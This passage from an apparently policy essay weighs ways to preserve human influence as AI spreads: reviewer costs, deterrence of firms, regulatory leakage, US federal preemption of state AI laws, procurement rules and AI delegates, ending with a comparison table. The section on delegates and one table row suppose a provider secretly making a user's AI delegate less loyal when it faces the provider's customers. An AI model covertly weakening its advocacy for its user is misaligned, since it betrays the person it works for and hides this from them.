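These sums leave out the benefit of human influence. An agency that reviewed a million decisions a year at the 1 percent rate would lose $5 million. At 15 minutes per decision and 1,500 working hours a year, it would employ about 170 reviewers. The loss already accounts for the errors they prevent, so the public would be paying about $30,000 a year for each person who knows the work and can refuse to do it. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would make money, but the agency would need only 33 reviewers.

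A legislature could reasonably pay $30,000 per reviewer in a police force or a welfare office and refuse to pay it in a parking department. The cost will probably rise, reaching about $75,000 per reviewer if a better model halves the errors that reviewers can prevent. Legislators who want to keep reviewers to preserve human influence should say so in the law instead of relying on accuracy to justify the cost.

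### When a firm obeys

A firm that cares only about money obeys a rule if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than what it would save by breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker set out this way of thinking about crime in 1968. If evasion saves $10 million and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty must exceed $200 million. If the firm expects to save $10 million a year for four years before anyone notices, the penalty must exceed $800 million.

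Few laws allow such penalties. Fines under the GDPR are usually capped at 4 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company would need a turnover of at least $5 billion before a regulator could fine it $200 million. The Uber fine was much larger, but Uber is a very large company. A small firm that can't pay its fine may go bankrupt.

Improving detection is usually easier. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of catching the firm, a penalty just over $20 million would be enough. Planted test cases, staffing records and rewards for employees who report violations would all help inspectors. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. But as a company replaces more of its staff, fewer employees are left who could report it.

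Many firms obey laws without doing this calculation, because their managers are honest or fear a scandal. Competition makes obeying harder if a dishonest rival can charge less. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If better AI raises the saving from evasion tenfold, the penalty must also rise tenfold to deter evasion as well as before.

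### How business escapes the rules

Leakage occurs when an activity moves to firms or places that a rule doesn't reach. If human review adds $50 to the price of an insurance policy, customers can switch to an insurer too small for the rule to cover. An insurer can also move its claims work to another state or country. Some governments may try to attract such business, as Delaware would with its proposal for AI-run companies.

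Kulveit and colleagues worry most about leakage between countries. A country that forgoes some of AI's benefits to protect human influence may grow more slowly than one that doesn't, so people could end up with the least influence in the strongest economies. They concede that limits on AI "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though they think stopgaps could be important steps towards something better. That prediction seems right for rules that make a country's exports more expensive, but it is less convincing for courts, schools and local government, which don't have to compete with foreign suppliers.

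### Federal attempts to override state laws

American states have passed many of the rules that could preserve human influence, and federal officials have spent more than a year trying to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November.

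President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

- In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
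- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one that relies mainly on notice. No court had ruled on the lawsuits by then. But legislators already had doubts about the 2024 law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

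The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an earlier draft from the two would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep rules that protect people more than the federal ones.

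The bill's exceptions matter more for human influence than its prohibitions. States could still regulate organisations that use AI, such as employers, insurers and hospitals, and most rules on human review apply to those organisations. States could also still decide what their own agencies buy. Legal disputes are more likely over a company that builds the AI it uses, since it could claim to be a developer.

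Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state rules to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. A state legislator drafting a law now would be safer regulating the use of AI than its development.

### Making rules harder to escape

A government can regulate companies based elsewhere if they serve customers in its territory, as the EU does through the GDPR. American states can do something similar. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. A state could likewise require a human to review any refusal of insurance to a resident, wherever the insurer keeps its computers. This would protect the resident but might not benefit local workers, because the reviewer could work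 in another country.

Border charges could protect local firms from foreign competitors that avoid an automation levy. The EU has introduced a similar charge for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods. Services would be harder to charge this way, because a foreign accountant's report arrives by email without passing through customs and may not reveal whether AI wrote it. Members of the World Trade Organization also agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and repeatedly renewed that agreement. It would be easier to collect a tax from the customer, as many countries do for foreign digital services.

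Governments can also set conditions when they buy things. Public purchasing accounts for roughly an eighth of the economy in rich countries. Since 1931, the Davis-Bacon Act has required contractors on federal construction projects to pay at least the local prevailing wage. A government could similarly require its suppliers to employ trained reviewers and inspect their work as a condition of payment. Suppliers could still automate everything they do for private customers.

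Treaties deal with leakage most directly, but they are slow and depend on powerful countries, as the weapons talks in Geneva showed. Under the global minimum tax agreed in 2021, if one country taxes a multinational's profits at less than 15 percent, others can collect the difference, so a country gains little by staying out. Even so, after the United States threatened to retaliate, the other G7 members agreed in 2025 to exempt American companies from key parts of the tax. A treaty on human review would face the same problem, and human review would be harder to check than a tax rate.

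### Giving people AI delegates

A government could help people keep up with AI instead of restricting it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests and can keep pace with the systems replacing people. A delegate could read a proposed zoning law overnight, explain how it would affect its user's street, and submit an objection. If a bank refused its user a loan, the delegate could contest the refusal and find other applicants with the same complaint, which individuals can rarely do themselves.

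This approach has a big advantage under competition, because people would want to use delegates and no country would fall behind by allowing them. It could also make existing rights more useful to people who lack time, money or confidence.

But delegates help only if they can persuade someone. In 2017, America's telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. If every citizen's delegate sent a thoughtful letter each week, officials would have to use AI to read them and might pay less attention to all of them. A delegate also can't replace the bargaining power people get from their work. It can negotiate well for a claims clerk, but an insurer that doesn't need clerks has little reason to concede anything.

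Most people would also get their delegate from a large AI company. The company could make the delegate slightly less persistent when the opponent was one of its customers, and users would struggle to notice. Rich people could buy better delegates. A law could require a delegate to be loyal to its user, as a lawyer must be to a client, and public models could provide a basic version for everyone. Neither measure would help someone who had stopped checking what the delegate did in their name. For decisions such as imprisonment or cutting off benefits, a delegate works best alongside a right to reach a human with the authority to change the result.

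### Comparing the policies

These ratings are judgements, and they assume that each law is well drafted.

| Policy | Influence protected | Cost | Ease of evasion | Need for coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and impact assessments | Low: they reveal delegation but don't stop it | Low: mostly paperwork | High: organisations often decide whether they are covered | Low: one government can require them |
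| Reserved decisions | High, but only for the decisions listed | Varies: high where AI is much safer | Medium: AI can shape the case before a human sees it | Low for courts, high for weapons |
| Rights to a human decision or review | Low to medium: they usually depend on people complaining | Low: few people ask | Medium: firms can appoint token reviewers | Low: the rule can follow the customer |
| Standards for reviewers and accountable executives | Medium: reviewers gain real power to refuse | Medium: careful review needs staff | Medium: planted cases expose careless review | Medium: rivals elsewhere avoid the staffing costs |
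| Limits on AI's legal powers | Medium: people keep formal control of property | Low now, but higher if AI-run firms become more efficient | High: owners can use nominees or offshore companies | High: one welcoming country can undermine the rest |
| Automation levies | Low: modest taxes save only jobs where AI is slightly cheaper | Medium: they also make useful AI more expensive | High: firms can run their own models or move work abroad | High: untaxed competitors can charge less |
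| Staged approval | Low, unless a lasting cap keeps people in the work | Medium: some patients and customers wait | Low for licensed services, where regulators control entry | Low: a state can run its own scheme |
| Labour agreements | High while a strike still hurts the employer | Medium: customers pay more | Medium: work can move to non-union firms | Medium: the union must cover the main competitors |
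| Public ownership | High with votes the public controls, low with payments alone | High: existing investors lose part of their stake | Medium: investors can fund new firms abroad | Medium: few countries have large AI companies |
| Competition policy | Medium: customers can leave, if they have money to spend | Low to medium: separating firms loses some efficiencies | Medium: firms can replace banned fees with new ones | Medium: the main providers operate worldwide |
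| Public and cooperative AI | Medium: institutions gain a supplier they can control | High: computing power and experts are expensive | Low: nobody has to be forced to use it | Low, though small countries gain by sharing costs |
| AI delegates | Uncertain: they can argue but have no labour to withhold | Low per person if AI stays cheap | Medium: a provider could secretly weaken their loyalty | Low: people have their own reasons to use them |
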